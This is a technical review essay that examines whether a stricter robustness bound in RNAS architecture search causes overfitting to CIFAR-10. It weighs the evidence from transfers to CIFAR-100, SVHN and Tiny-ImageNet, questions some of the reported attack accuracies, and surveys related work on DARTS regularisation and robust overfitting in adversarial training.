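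As H shrinks, PGD20 accuracy gradually rises on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and SVHN it rises at first and then falls rapidly. The best H therefore depends on the dataset. RNAS-H beats RNAS-L on both transfer datasets in the sweep, so the decline begins before H falls to 0.00001.

This is better evidence than the comparison of two architectures, because a trend across many bounds is harder to attribute to one lucky search. But the robustness curves use PGD20 rather than AutoAttack and have no error bars. Qian and colleagues also do not explain how they chose the two bounds they tested in full. If they chose them after looking at the curves, the gap between RNAS-H and RNAS-L could be larger than a typical gap between neighbouring bounds.

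When discussing the three transfers, the researchers write that RNAS-L "may" overfit the original dataset and that its performance elsewhere drops "a little". After the sweep, they write more firmly that the result "indicates that too small an H makes the model overfit CIFAR-10". The curves show that a tighter bound goes with better results on CIFAR-10 and worse results elsewhere, but not why. A loss of useful capacity or some other change in the cells might produce similar curves.

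### How much could chance explain?

Qian and colleagues report one number per architecture and attack, with no repeated searches, no repeated training and no error bars. The size of the test set still gives a rough idea of one source of error. If two networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n test images each, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

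A gap smaller than two standard errors is usually weak evidence of a real difference.

| Searched on | Retrained on | More robust under AutoAttack | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | RNAS-L | 1.80 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | RNAS-H | 0.92 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | RNAS-H | 1.37 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | RNAS-H | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
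| Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet | RNAS-L | 0.92 | 0.61 | 1.5 |

The calculation for Tiny-ImageNet assumes 10,000 test images. Mok and colleagues used 5,000, but Qian and colleagues report accuracies such as 26.49%, which isn't possible with 5,000 images because every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.02%.

Because the claim is about a reversal, the change in the gap between datasets is a better measure than the CIFAR-100 gap alone, which could easily be noise. The advantage shifts toward RNAS-H by 2.7 points (2.9 standard errors) from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, and by 3.2 points (4.0 standard errors) from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. The limited number of test images is not a good explanation for shifts that large.

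The two networks were tested on the same images, but the formula assumes they were tested on different ones. Both networks tend to misclassify the same hard images, so the true sampling error is probably somewhat smaller than the formula gives. An exact calculation would need the results for each image, which Qian and colleagues do not provide.

Training also adds noise, because the same architecture ends up with different weights each time. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) retrained larger versions of AdvRush and RACL and reports spreads of 0.10 to 0.20 points under AutoAttack on the two CIFAR datasets, which are too small to change the conclusions. Results on SVHN look less stable. *Make Some Noise* (2022), which trains with a single-step attack that needs less compute, reports a spread of 0.37 points there for a large network.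 If RNAS-H and RNAS-L each varied that much, the gap between them on SVHN would fall from 3.7 standard errors to about 2.1.

Nobody has measured how much the search results vary between runs in this experiment. Each search starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so a second search under the same bound could return different cells. With only one search per bound, the difference between RNAS-H and RNAS-L combines the effect of H with random variation between searches.

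This is also why the three transfers, which all compare the same two architectures, should not count as three separate confirmations. If the looser search happened to find a design that suits most datasets, RNAS-H would do better in all three transfers, whatever effect H has in general. The direct search on Tiny-ImageNet adds a second pair of architectures, but the gap between them is only 1.5 standard errors.

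### The attacks do not agree on CIFAR-10

The reversal requires RNAS-L to be more robust than RNAS-H on CIFAR-10, and support for that depends on the attack. With 20 PGD steps, RNAS-L leads by 1.37 points. With 100 steps, its accuracy drops to 53.70% while RNAS-H's hardly changes, at 53.35%, so the lead shrinks to 0.35 points, or half a standard error. Under AutoAttack, the lead is 1.80 points.

The order reverses under the Carlini–Wagner attack, with 50.74% for RNAS-H and 45.57% for RNAS-L. The looser design does better under this attack in all five comparisons.

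| Searched on | Retrained on | Carlini–Wagner, RNAS-H | Carlini–Wagner, RNAS-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 50.74 | 45.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 29.84 | 20.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 63.64 | 61.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 24.27 | 22.83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet | 26.47 | 20.85 |

If these figures are correct, they undermine the overfitting claim, because RNAS-L would have no advantage on CIFAR-10 that it could lose on new datasets. The looser bound would give better architectures everywhere.

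There are good reasons to doubt the reported accuracies under attack. AutoAttack counts an image as defended only if all four of its attacks fail, so another attack with the same perturbation limit should rarely reduce accuracy much further. Yet for RNAS-L, Carlini–Wagner accuracy is below AutoAttack accuracy in every row, by as much as 14 percentage points on SVHN. It is also lower for 12 of the 19 architectures that Qian and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

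Other papers find the opposite order. In *RNAS-CL* (2023), an unrelated method despite its name, accuracy under a version of the attack with a fixed limit of 8/255 was higher than AutoAttack accuracy for every network, for instance 48.33% against 39.28%. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* likewise reports 54.53% against 52.67% for one size of AdvRush.

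The original Carlini–Wagner attack penalises large changes to an image but sets no fixed limit on their size. With c = 0.5, it may therefore exceed 8/255 on some images and stop early on others. That would explain why it is stronger than AutoAttack on some networks but unusually weak on others. On Tiny-ImageNet, for example, ResNet18 has 25.61% accuracy under this attack but only 18.80% under single-step FGSM. This explanation is a guess, because Qian and colleagues state that all their attacks respect the 8/255 limit. If it is right, the Carlini–Wagner results measure something different from the other columns, and AutoAttack remains the better guide. Otherwise, AutoAttack has missed many successful attacks on RNAS-L, and its ranking on CIFAR-10 cannot be trusted.

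### The SVHN numbers are too high

The gap is statistically clearest on SVHN, but the accuracies there are hard to believe. RNAS-H classifies 91.46% of the test images correctly under PGD20 and 77.26% under AutoAttack, a drop of 14 points, compared with two to four points on the other datasets.

A wide gap between PGD and AutoAttack usually means that PGD is missing adversarial examples. Croce and Hein found extreme cases, including a CIFAR-10 defence whose reported accuracy of 66.9% fell to 26.9% under AutoAttack. Weak or misleading gradients on SVHN could therefore explain why accuracy under PGD20 is 91%, but not why it is still so high under AutoAttack.

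Several papers give results for SVHN at the same limit of 8/255. *CIFS* (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-18. *Make Some Noise*, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) all used WRN-28-10, a network about ten times the size of RNAS-H. The last two also trained on images from a generative model.

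| Source | Network | Generated training images | Robust accuracy on SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFS* | ResNet-18 | No | 40.6 |
| *Make Some Noise* | WRN-28-10 | No | 40.5 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | WRN-28-10 | No | 56.8 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | WRN-28-10 | Yes | 61.1 |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | WRN-28-10 | Yes, 50 million | 64.0 |
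| Qian and colleagues | ResNet18 | No | 63.4 |
| Qian and colleagues | RNAS-H | No | 77.3 |

RNAS-H beats a much larger network trained with 50 million extra images by 13 points. Even the plain ResNet18 that Qian and colleagues used as a baseline nearly matches that network, and it scores 23 points above the ResNet-18 in *CIFS*. The attacks differ slightly between papers, but not enough to explain these gaps. A clever architecture can't explain the baseline's high score either, because ResNet18 is a standard design.

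Mok and colleagues had already reported a high SVHN figure, 91.14% under PGD20 for AdvRush, and suggested that on easier datasets a robust architecture might be enough, even without advanced training methods. *When NAS Meets Robustness* contradicts this. It reports 46.08% for ResNet-18 on SVHN under PGD100, while Mok and colleagues found 69.51% under PGD20 and Qian and colleagues found 68.18% under PGD100. It lists the same number of epochs and the same learning rates for SVHN as Mok and colleagues do. The extra attack steps can't explain the difference either, since Mok and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost only 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 between 20 and 100 steps.

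Some unreported detail of the training or the attack probably differs. Results on SVHN are known to be fragile at this limit. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that adversarial training with its settings gave "weak and inconsistent results" at 8/255, and used 4/255 instead. RNAS-H and RNAS-L presumably went through the same procedure, so their order on SVHN could still be right. But the 1.37-point gap between them is weak evidence when both numbers may be off by 15 points or more.

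### The comparison with earlier methods

In the published results, RNAS-L overfits but still matches or beats AdvRush, the previous best method, after transfer. Its AutoAttack accuracy is higher on CIFAR-100 (27.37% against 26.46%), SVHN (75.89% against 75.52%) and Tiny-ImageNet (23.02% against 22.78%), but the SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet gaps are no larger than one standard error and are better described as ties. Qian and colleagues call the transferred RNAS-L "comparative or even better".

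The AdvRush baseline may also be too low. On CIFAR-10, Mok and colleagues measured 50.05% accuracy under AutoAttack for AdvRush, their own architecture, whereas Qian and colleagues report 48.29%. This 1.76-point difference is almost as large as the one between RNAS-H and RNAS-L. With the higher figure, RNAS-H's lead over AdvRush on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 2.25 points to about half a point.

Qian and colleagues state that they trained every model for 600 epochs with the same settings. But several of their baseline figures match those of Mok and colleagues to the hundredth of a percent, even though Mok and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on SVHN and 90 on Tiny-ImageNet. The matches include the clean SVHN accuracies of ResNet18 (92.06%) and DenseNet121 (93.72%), and the FGSM and PGD20 accuracies of AdvRush on Tiny-ImageNet (25.20% and 23.58%). The clean and FGSM accuracies listed for DARTS on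 Tiny-ImageNet equal the earlier figures for P-DARTS, a different architecture. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely, so some of the baseline figures may come from the earlier paper. This weakens the comparison between RNAS and other methods, but does not directly affect the comparison between RNAS-H and RNAS-L, for which no earlier figures existed.

### Could someone repeat the experiment?

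The conference's page for the paper by Qian and colleagues doesn't link to code or a supplement, and neither does the second author's page. There appear to be no public reviews of the paper and no independent replication of its H comparison. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* retrained AdvRush and RACL but did not include RNAS among its baselines.

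Even retraining the two finished architectures would take guesswork, because the drawings of the cells label each connection only as convolution, pooling or identity, and the search space has four kinds of convolution and two kinds of pooling. Anyone checking the reversal without the original files would have to run the search again, and H = 0.00001 might not be equally strict in a new implementation.

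## How could a tighter constraint fit one dataset too closely?

Qian and colleagues explain the reversal by calling architecture search "dataset-dependent". They argue that a stricter bound ties the architecture more closely to CIFAR-10, so it does worse on other datasets. The first claim is sound because RNAS measures distortion on CIFAR-10 images. The second holds only if some of the changes that lower distortion on CIFAR-10 also do harm on the other datasets, which nobody has checked.

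### Fitting the images or fitting the dataset

The stricter search also improved results on CIFAR-10's test images, which suggests that it fitted CIFAR-10 in general and not just quirks of the 25,000 validation images.

Statistical theory gives a rough idea of how large a sample effect could be. For a single network chosen in advance, there is at most a 5% chance that its accuracy on 25,000 images differs from its true accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. A search compares many networks and tends to favour the lucky ones. The union bound allows for this by adding up the chances of error for all N candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's accuracy on n images is off by more than

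$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With N = 10¹⁸ possible pairs of cells, 25,000 images and δ = 0.05, t is 3.0 points. That is only about two points more than for a single network, because t depends on N only through its logarithm. Liu and colleagues also count about 10²⁵ configurations before DARTS discards the weaker edges, which raises t to 3.5 points.

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) prove a similar bound in *Generalization in Deep Learning*. They point out that N must include every model the search could have reached, not only the ones it visited.

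The calculation is only a rough guide for RNAS because it assumes that the validation images don't influence the weights. In RNAS they influence α, which affects how the weights train. The three-point bound is also larger than the AutoAttack gaps between RNAS-H and RNAS-L, so it can't rule out a sample effect on its own. The results on CIFAR-10's test images are better evidence.

Counting finished cells also ignores the fact that α varies continuously during the search. Oymak, Li and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Architecture Search with Train-Validation Split*, prove a bound for this case. Let L(α) be the expected loss on new images after training the weights under α, and let L̂ be the loss on n_val validation images. With probability at least 1 − 2e^−τ,

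$$\sup_{\alpha}\big|L(\alpha)-\hat L_{val}(\alpha)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{C(\bar h+\tau)}{n_{val}}}$$

Here h̄ is the effective number of architecture parameters, multiplied by a logarithm that grows with the trained network's sensitivity to α. C is an unspecified constant, so the bound shows how the gap shrinks as images are added, but not its exact size. The validation set needs to be larger than h̄, regardless of how many weights the network has.

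DARTS has 224 architecture parameters, one for each of eight operations on each of 14 edges in two types of cell. Oymak and colleagues ran its search phase on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training images and between 20 and 1,000 validation images. With 100 validation images or fewer, the search overfitted them. By about 250 images, the validation error followed the test error closely, although the gap widened in later epochs. RNAS has a hundred times that number of validation images, so by the square-root rule its gap should be about a tenth as large. However, Oymak and colleagues trained without attacks, and an adversarial search might need more images.

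Sample effects occur in practice. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that evolutionary algorithms found architectures with higher validation accuracy on CIFAR-100 than a simple local search did, but lost this lead on the test images between 100 and 18,000 evaluations because they had overfitted the validation set more. After 100,000 evaluations there was no significant difference.

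Both bounds assume that the validation and test images come from the same source. More CIFAR-10 images would shrink the sample effect towards zero but would not reduce the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Why a tighter bound need not act as a regulariser

Compare an ordinary cap, c, on the size of the weights with the RNAS constraint:

$$\|w\|_2^2\le c\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{F}(\alpha;\,w,\,\mathcal{D})\le H$$

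The weights that the cap permits don't depend on the images. Lowering c leaves fewer candidates, so there are fewer chances of a lucky fit. If a rule fixed in advance reduced the 10¹⁸ pairs of cells to 10⁹, the union bound would fall from 3.0 points to 2.2.

Lowering H also leaves fewer architectures, but N has to include every architecture that could meet the constraint on some other set of images. A stricter H can therefore exclude most architectures in any one search but barely change the guarantee.

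In *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) prove guarantees for sets of candidates that depend on the data. Their bound depends partly on the set's stability, which is roughly how little the set changes when one example is replaced. The set in RNAS is probably stable in this sense, because network vulnerability is an average over many images and one image hardly changes it. Replacing every photograph with an image of a house number could change the set much more.

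A model can also meet a constraint on the data used to enforce it but violate it on new data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) discusses classifiers that must treat groups of people similarly. If a classifier barely meets an 80% parity target on its training examples, it will probably fall slightly short on new ones.

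Their remedy is to enforce the limit on a separate validation set, which they use to choose the multipliers. These do the same job as μ in the RNAS projection. The size of the violation then no longer depends on the model's complexity. This guarantee covers new examples from the same source, but not a different dataset such as SVHN.

### A reversal needs a conflict between datasets

Distortion on CIFAR-10 is an imperfect guide to distortion on other datasets, but this doesn't mean that continually lowering CIFAR-10 distortion must eventually make results on those datasets worse.

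Suppose that distortion on dataset A and distortion on dataset B have a correlation of 0.5 across architectures, and that the relation is a straight line. Measure both in standard deviations. An architecture whose distortion on A is r below average then has an expected distortion on B of

$$0.5\,r \text{ below average}$$

A reduction of two on A brings an average reduction of one on B, and a reduction of four brings two, so a stricter limit still helps on B. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the stricter architecture should on average be slightly better on B. The sweep over H does not fit this pattern, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and SVHN fell once the bound became strict enough.

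The feature-distortion account can explain that fall only if lowering distortion on A at some point raises it on B. In an invented example, the first two units of reduction on A come from structure that both datasets share, such as removing an operation that amplifies any disturbance. After that, only changes specific to A are left, and each further unit of reduction on A raises distortion on B by 0.5.

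| Reduction on A | Change in distortion on B |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 + (2 × 0.5) = −1 |
| 6 | −2 + (4 × 0.5) = 0 |

These numbers are made up for illustration. The architecture with a reduction of four does better than the one with a reduction of two on dataset A, but worse on dataset B. With a reduction of six, the benefit on B is gone.

When the reductions on A are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, their correlation with the reductions on B is 0.53, almost the same as in the straight-line case. A single correlation across all architectures therefore can't show whether a tighter limit will hurt generalisation. Anyone testing for a conflict would need to look at the architectures that only the strictest limits produce.

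The order of the changes also matters. If the search made the changes specific to A first, results on B would get worse and then better, the opposite of the published curves. The shared changes might come first because the RNAS projection moves α in the direction that lowers distortion fastest, and dampening many features probably lowers it faster than dampening a few, though this explanation is a guess.

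Robustness on one dataset could conflict with robustness on another, because each edge in a finished cell has only one operation. If pooling dampens a pattern that CIFAR-10 attacks exploit, and a 5×5 convolution dampens one that SVHN attacks exploit, the edge can have only one of those operations.

One could test this explanation by retraining RNAS-H and RNAS-L on each dataset and measuring their network vulnerability there. If the datasets conflict in this way, RNAS-L should be less vulnerable than RNAS-H on CIFAR-10 and more vulnerable on the others. If RNAS-L were less vulnerable on every dataset but still less robust after transfer, the cause would be something else, such as a loss of capacity.

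### What might be peculiar to CIFAR-10?

An architecture could be suited to CIFAR-10's image size, textures, number of classes or non-robust features. The last possibility fits best with the theory behind RNAS. If different patterns predict the class in another dataset, protecting the patterns that matter in CIFAR-10 might help little there.

RNAS-H was more robust than RNAS-L on all three target datasets, which differ from CIFAR-10 in several ways. Image size can't explain the results on CIFAR-100 or SVHN, whose images are 32×32 like CIFAR-10's, and the number of classes can't explain the result on SVHN, which also has ten. A single cause would have to be something that distinguishes all three datasets from CIFAR-10, such as texture or non-robust features, but each dataset could have its own cause.

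Qian and colleagues did not vary these properties one at a time, so none of them has been properly tested. A simple test would be to retrain both architectures on ten classes from CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet images shrunk to 32×32, and on CIFAR-10 images blurred to remove fine texture, and see in which cases RNAS-L loses its lead.

### An earlier case, without attacks

Before RNAS, *Neural Architecture Refinement* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) had already defined architecture overfitting in much the same sense. It compared an architecture found on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a hand-designed network widened for a fair comparison. Both were then retrained on a large collection of faces and tested on whether they could identify pairs of photographs showing the same person. LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB30 are three standard sets of photograph pairs for this task.

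| Test | Searched architecture (%) | ResNet-20 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43 | 94.15 | +1.28 |
| LFW | 97.85 | 98.36 | −0.51 |
| CFP-FP | 88.97 | 89.99 | −1.02 |
| AgeDB30 | 86.33 | 88.28 | −1.95 |

The searched architecture does better than the other network on the dataset it was searched on, but worse on all three face tests. Given the number of test images and pairs, each gap is about two standard errors or more. The two networks have a similar number of weights, so Jiang and colleagues rule out a difference in capacity as the cause.

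This shows that a reversal can happen without attacks or a robustness constraint. But it involves only one pair of architectures, with no repeated searches, and recognising faces is very different from classifying images of frogs and trucks. It also compares a searched design with a hand-made one, so it provides no evidence about how strict a search should be.

Their explanation differs from that of Qian and colleagues. The search they studied uses reinforcement learning. It samples architectures, trains each one briefly and rewards the choices that appear in accurate ones. With 12 nodes and six operations, there are about 2 × 10⁹ ways to assign the operations but about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to place the skip connections, so a few samples give a very noisy estimate of which skip connections are useful. Brief training also biases the search towards shallow networks with many skip connections, because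 they learn quickly at first. The search can therefore settle on connections that looked good only on the search task.

To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues kept the skip connections of a good hand-designed network and searched only over its operations. On face datasets, the refined networks matched or beat the original after retraining on a second dataset. In image classification, one refined version of ResNet-18 gained 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 but lost 0.21 on ImageNet. A version with fewer searched positions gained on both, though all these differences are too small to be strong evidence.

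*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, reports that the best cells found on a small dataset such as CIFAR-10 typically transfer well to a large one such as ImageNet, so transfer does not usually reverse rankings. It also reports that architectures in the DARTS space perform fairly similarly. When two designs are this close, a small change can reverse their ranking without making either one bad.

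### Why stronger regularisation helped DARTS

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues found that DARTS often chose poor cells, and that regularising the weights more strongly during the search led to better ones. This is the strongest evidence that seems to contradict the idea that a tighter constraint can cause overfitting.

"Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search" tests DARTS in four reduced search spaces. S1 offers two preselected operations on each edge. S2 offers a 3×3 separable convolution or a skip connection, and S3 adds the zero operation. S4 offers the convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise. DARTS filled most edges in the first three spaces with operations without weights, and in S4 it chose noise for five of the eight edges in a cell.

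The researchers regularised the search partly by masking random parts of the images and internal features. They did not change how they trained the finished networks. The table gives averages over three searches on CIFAR-10, with the maximum probability of dropping a path set to 0 or 0.6.

| Search space | Supernet validation accuracy, 0 (%) | Supernet validation accuracy, 0.6 (%) | Final test accuracy, 0 (%) | Final test accuracy, 0.6 (%) |
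|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| S2 | 88.4 | 79.9 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| S3 | 88.9 | 79.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| S4 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 93.1 | 96.5 |

Stronger masking lowered the supernet's accuracy by 8 to 12 points but improved the final networks. In S3, a setting of 0.4 worked better still, at 96.8%. Larger L2 penalties, which discourage large weights, also improved the final networks.

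Zela and colleagues searched for networks that estimate depth from pairs of images, using the FlyingThings3D dataset, and also tested them on a second dataset, Sintel, which comes from an animated film. As they strengthened regularisation by increasing the random alterations to the training images from none to the strongest setting, the error fell from 3.83 to 2.33 on FlyingThings3D and from 5.69 to 3.76 on Sintel. However, they did not retrain on Sintel, so the weights transferred along with the architecture. The network had also grown from 9.65 to 12.25 million weights.

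They describe the failure of ordinary DARTS as architecture overfitting, but a shortage of validation images is unlikely to be the main cause. DARTS had 25,000 validation images, and Oymak and colleagues found only a small gap with 250. The mismatch between the supernet and the finished network is a better explanation. Zela and colleagues tested DARTS in a space of 81 architectures, all of which they had trained in advance. DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it, while the supernet's validation error stayed low throughout.

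Zela and colleagues trace this to the last step of the search, which replaces each blend with one operation. If the validation loss rises steeply around the chosen α, even a small move to the nearest finished architecture can greatly reduce accuracy. Across 24 architectures in S1, the sharpness of this rise, measured as the loss's largest second derivative with respect to α, had a correlation of 0.867 with the final test error. Stronger regularisation kept the loss flatter around α.

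Their result and the RNAS result can both be true because the two kinds of tightening work differently. Masking and L2 penalties make it harder for the supernet's weights to fit CIFAR-10. A smaller H requires the supernet to do better on a quantity computed from CIFAR-10 images, which gives the search one more thing to fit. A smaller H also doesn't directly flatten the validation loss around α.

The best strength of regularisation also depends on the dataset. The default L2 strength in DARTS was tuned on CIFAR-10. In the full DARTS search space, a version that tries several strengths and keeps the best result did no better than ordinary DARTS on CIFAR-10, with an error of 2.95% against 2.91%. When Zela and colleagues searched directly on other datasets, this version cut the error from 20.58% to 18.01% on CIFAR-100 and from 2.46% to 2.17% on SVHN.

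Too much regularisation also does harm, but the harm is easier to detect. In the space of 81 architectures, a very large L2 penalty raised both validation and test error on CIFAR-10. In RNAS, by contrast, PGD20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving as H fell, so someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 would have had no reason to stop lowering H.

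## What is known about overfitting in adversarially trained networks?

The reversal between RNAS-H and RNAS-L may come from the retraining rather than the search. Qian and colleagues retrained both architectures on every dataset, and adversarial training that runs too long can lower a network's robust accuracy by six to eight points. The two architectures differ by only one to two points.

### Robust accuracy peaks and then falls

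In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving, so engineers often train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images peaks partway through and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

The networks for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were trained for 200 epochs, using PGD with ten steps. The ImageNet experiment continued training a network that another group had already trained adversarially. The table compares the lowest robust error (the share of test images misclassified under attack) during training with the average over the last five epochs. The clean errors come from the same epochs.

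| Dataset | Attack limit | Lowest robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Increase (points) | Clean error, then and at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2, 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9, 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3, 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0, 50.5 |

The ImageNet increase is imprecise because the final error had a standard deviation of almost nine points across epochs, compared with about 0.4 on the other datasets. Clean error on the three smaller datasets was slightly lower at the end of training, so someone who tracked only clean error would think the extra training had helped.

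When overfitting starts depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust error dropped just after the first cut and then rose for most of the remaining training. On SVHN they started at 0.01, and overfitting began before any cut. They concluded that overfitting starts once the learning rate is low enough. A plausible reason is that large steps keep the weights from fitting individual training images too closely.

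Rice and colleagues tried four schedules that lowered the learning rate more gradually, one of them 500 epochs long. All four still led to overfitting, and their best checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) were less robust than the best one from the schedule with sudden cuts.

### Why early stopping worked best

Rice and colleagues chose when to stop training by measuring robust accuracy on images held out from training. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 held-out images were enough. The ResNet-18 checkpoint they selected had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

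Early stopping was compared with other remedies, each run to the end of training with its best setting. Cutout, which masks a patch of each training image, ended with an error of 48.8%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 49.1%. An L1 penalty on the weights ended at 53.0%, and an L2 penalty ended above 51%. Stronger penalties stopped the late rise in error, but only by making the network worse throughout training.

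With 500,000 extra images labelled by another network, the error averaged 47.1% at the end of training and varied by several percentage points between epochs. Adding early stopping reduced the error to 40.2%. This was the only combination that clearly beat early stopping alone.

The choice of checkpoint had already distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Its inventors reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance. But that figure depended on stopping training soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained a network with TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with the same kind of network, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached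 42.3% under the same attack. The choice of checkpoint could distort a comparison of two architectures in the same way.

Rice and colleagues also varied a network's width (the number of channels in each layer) and found overfitting at every width. As training continued, robust error rose from 43.2% to 51.4% with a width factor of 10, and from 41.8% to 48.8% with a factor of 20. The wider network was more robust at both stages and lost 7.0 percentage points instead of 8.2, although classical statistics predicts that larger models overfit more. Two architectures can therefore differ by about a percentage point in how much robustness they lose to long training.

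### What might the network be fitting?

Researchers have not agreed on a cause. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021; not the group that developed RACL) attribute the overfitting to the training labels. A label normally assigns 100% probability to one class, which suits a clear photograph. But some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack pushes them closer. A good classifier should have low confidence in its predictions for these attacked images. However, the training loss keeps falling only if the network becomes highly confident, so late in training it memorises them.

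Two networks trained from different random starts had trouble with the same images. Their rankings of the training images by loss had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The difficulty therefore comes mostly from the images and not from chance in one training run. This is consistent with the explanation that memorising the hard images causes the decline, but does not prove it.

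Their remedy, temporal ensembling, tests the idea more directly. It keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises a prediction on the attacked image that departs from this average:

$$L\big(f(x_i'),\,y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f(x_i')-\hat p_i\big\|_2^2$$

Here f(x′_i) is the prediction for the attacked version of image i, p̂_i is the running average, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the network has been unsure about an image for many epochs, the penalty grows as the network becomes more certain.

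The table gives AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Label smoothing moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. Distillation trains a network to match another network's outputs, and weight averaging uses the average of a network's weights over many training steps. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which filters images with suspect labels out of the other's training data.

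| Training method | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42 | 49.83 | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

Three of these methods almost remove the decline and raise the peak by two to three points. The differences among the three are small, and Dong and colleagues give no measure of spread for them. On SVHN, temporal ensembling cut the decline from 8.4 points to 0.8.

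In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed images from training and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Overfitting still occurred when they removed images with a large loss shortly before it would have started, but it disappeared when, from the beginning of training, they removed images with a small loss. They argue that as a network becomes more robust, the attack no longer makes some images difficult, and that continuing to train on these images causes overfitting. Their remedy keeps the easy images but artificially raises their loss.

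If hard images with unsuitable labels were the only cause, removing images with a large loss should have helped, as co-teaching did. But the two accounts may overlap. Most of the harm came from images whose loss started higher and became small only late in training, as would be expected if the network were memorising difficult images. Removing every image once its loss becomes small would also prevent memorisation, because the network could never fit any image closely.

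More recently, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that overfitting occurs as the network shifts from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, to features that belong to one class. Wheels help the network rule out frogs and birds, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Early in training, the benefit outweighs the harm. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have. This leaves it with less evidence when an attack disturbs those features.

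Adversarially trained networks may overfit because they lose features that are shared between classes. To test this, researchers calculated how much each feature contributes to each class's score on attacked images, then measured how similar these contributions are between classes. The similarity score rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. With distillation, neither the score nor the accuracy fell much. The researchers also proved, for a simplified model with three classes, that training against a strong enough attack removes the shared features even though keeping them would improve robust accuracy. The measurements on real networks are correlations, so losing shared features could be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause.

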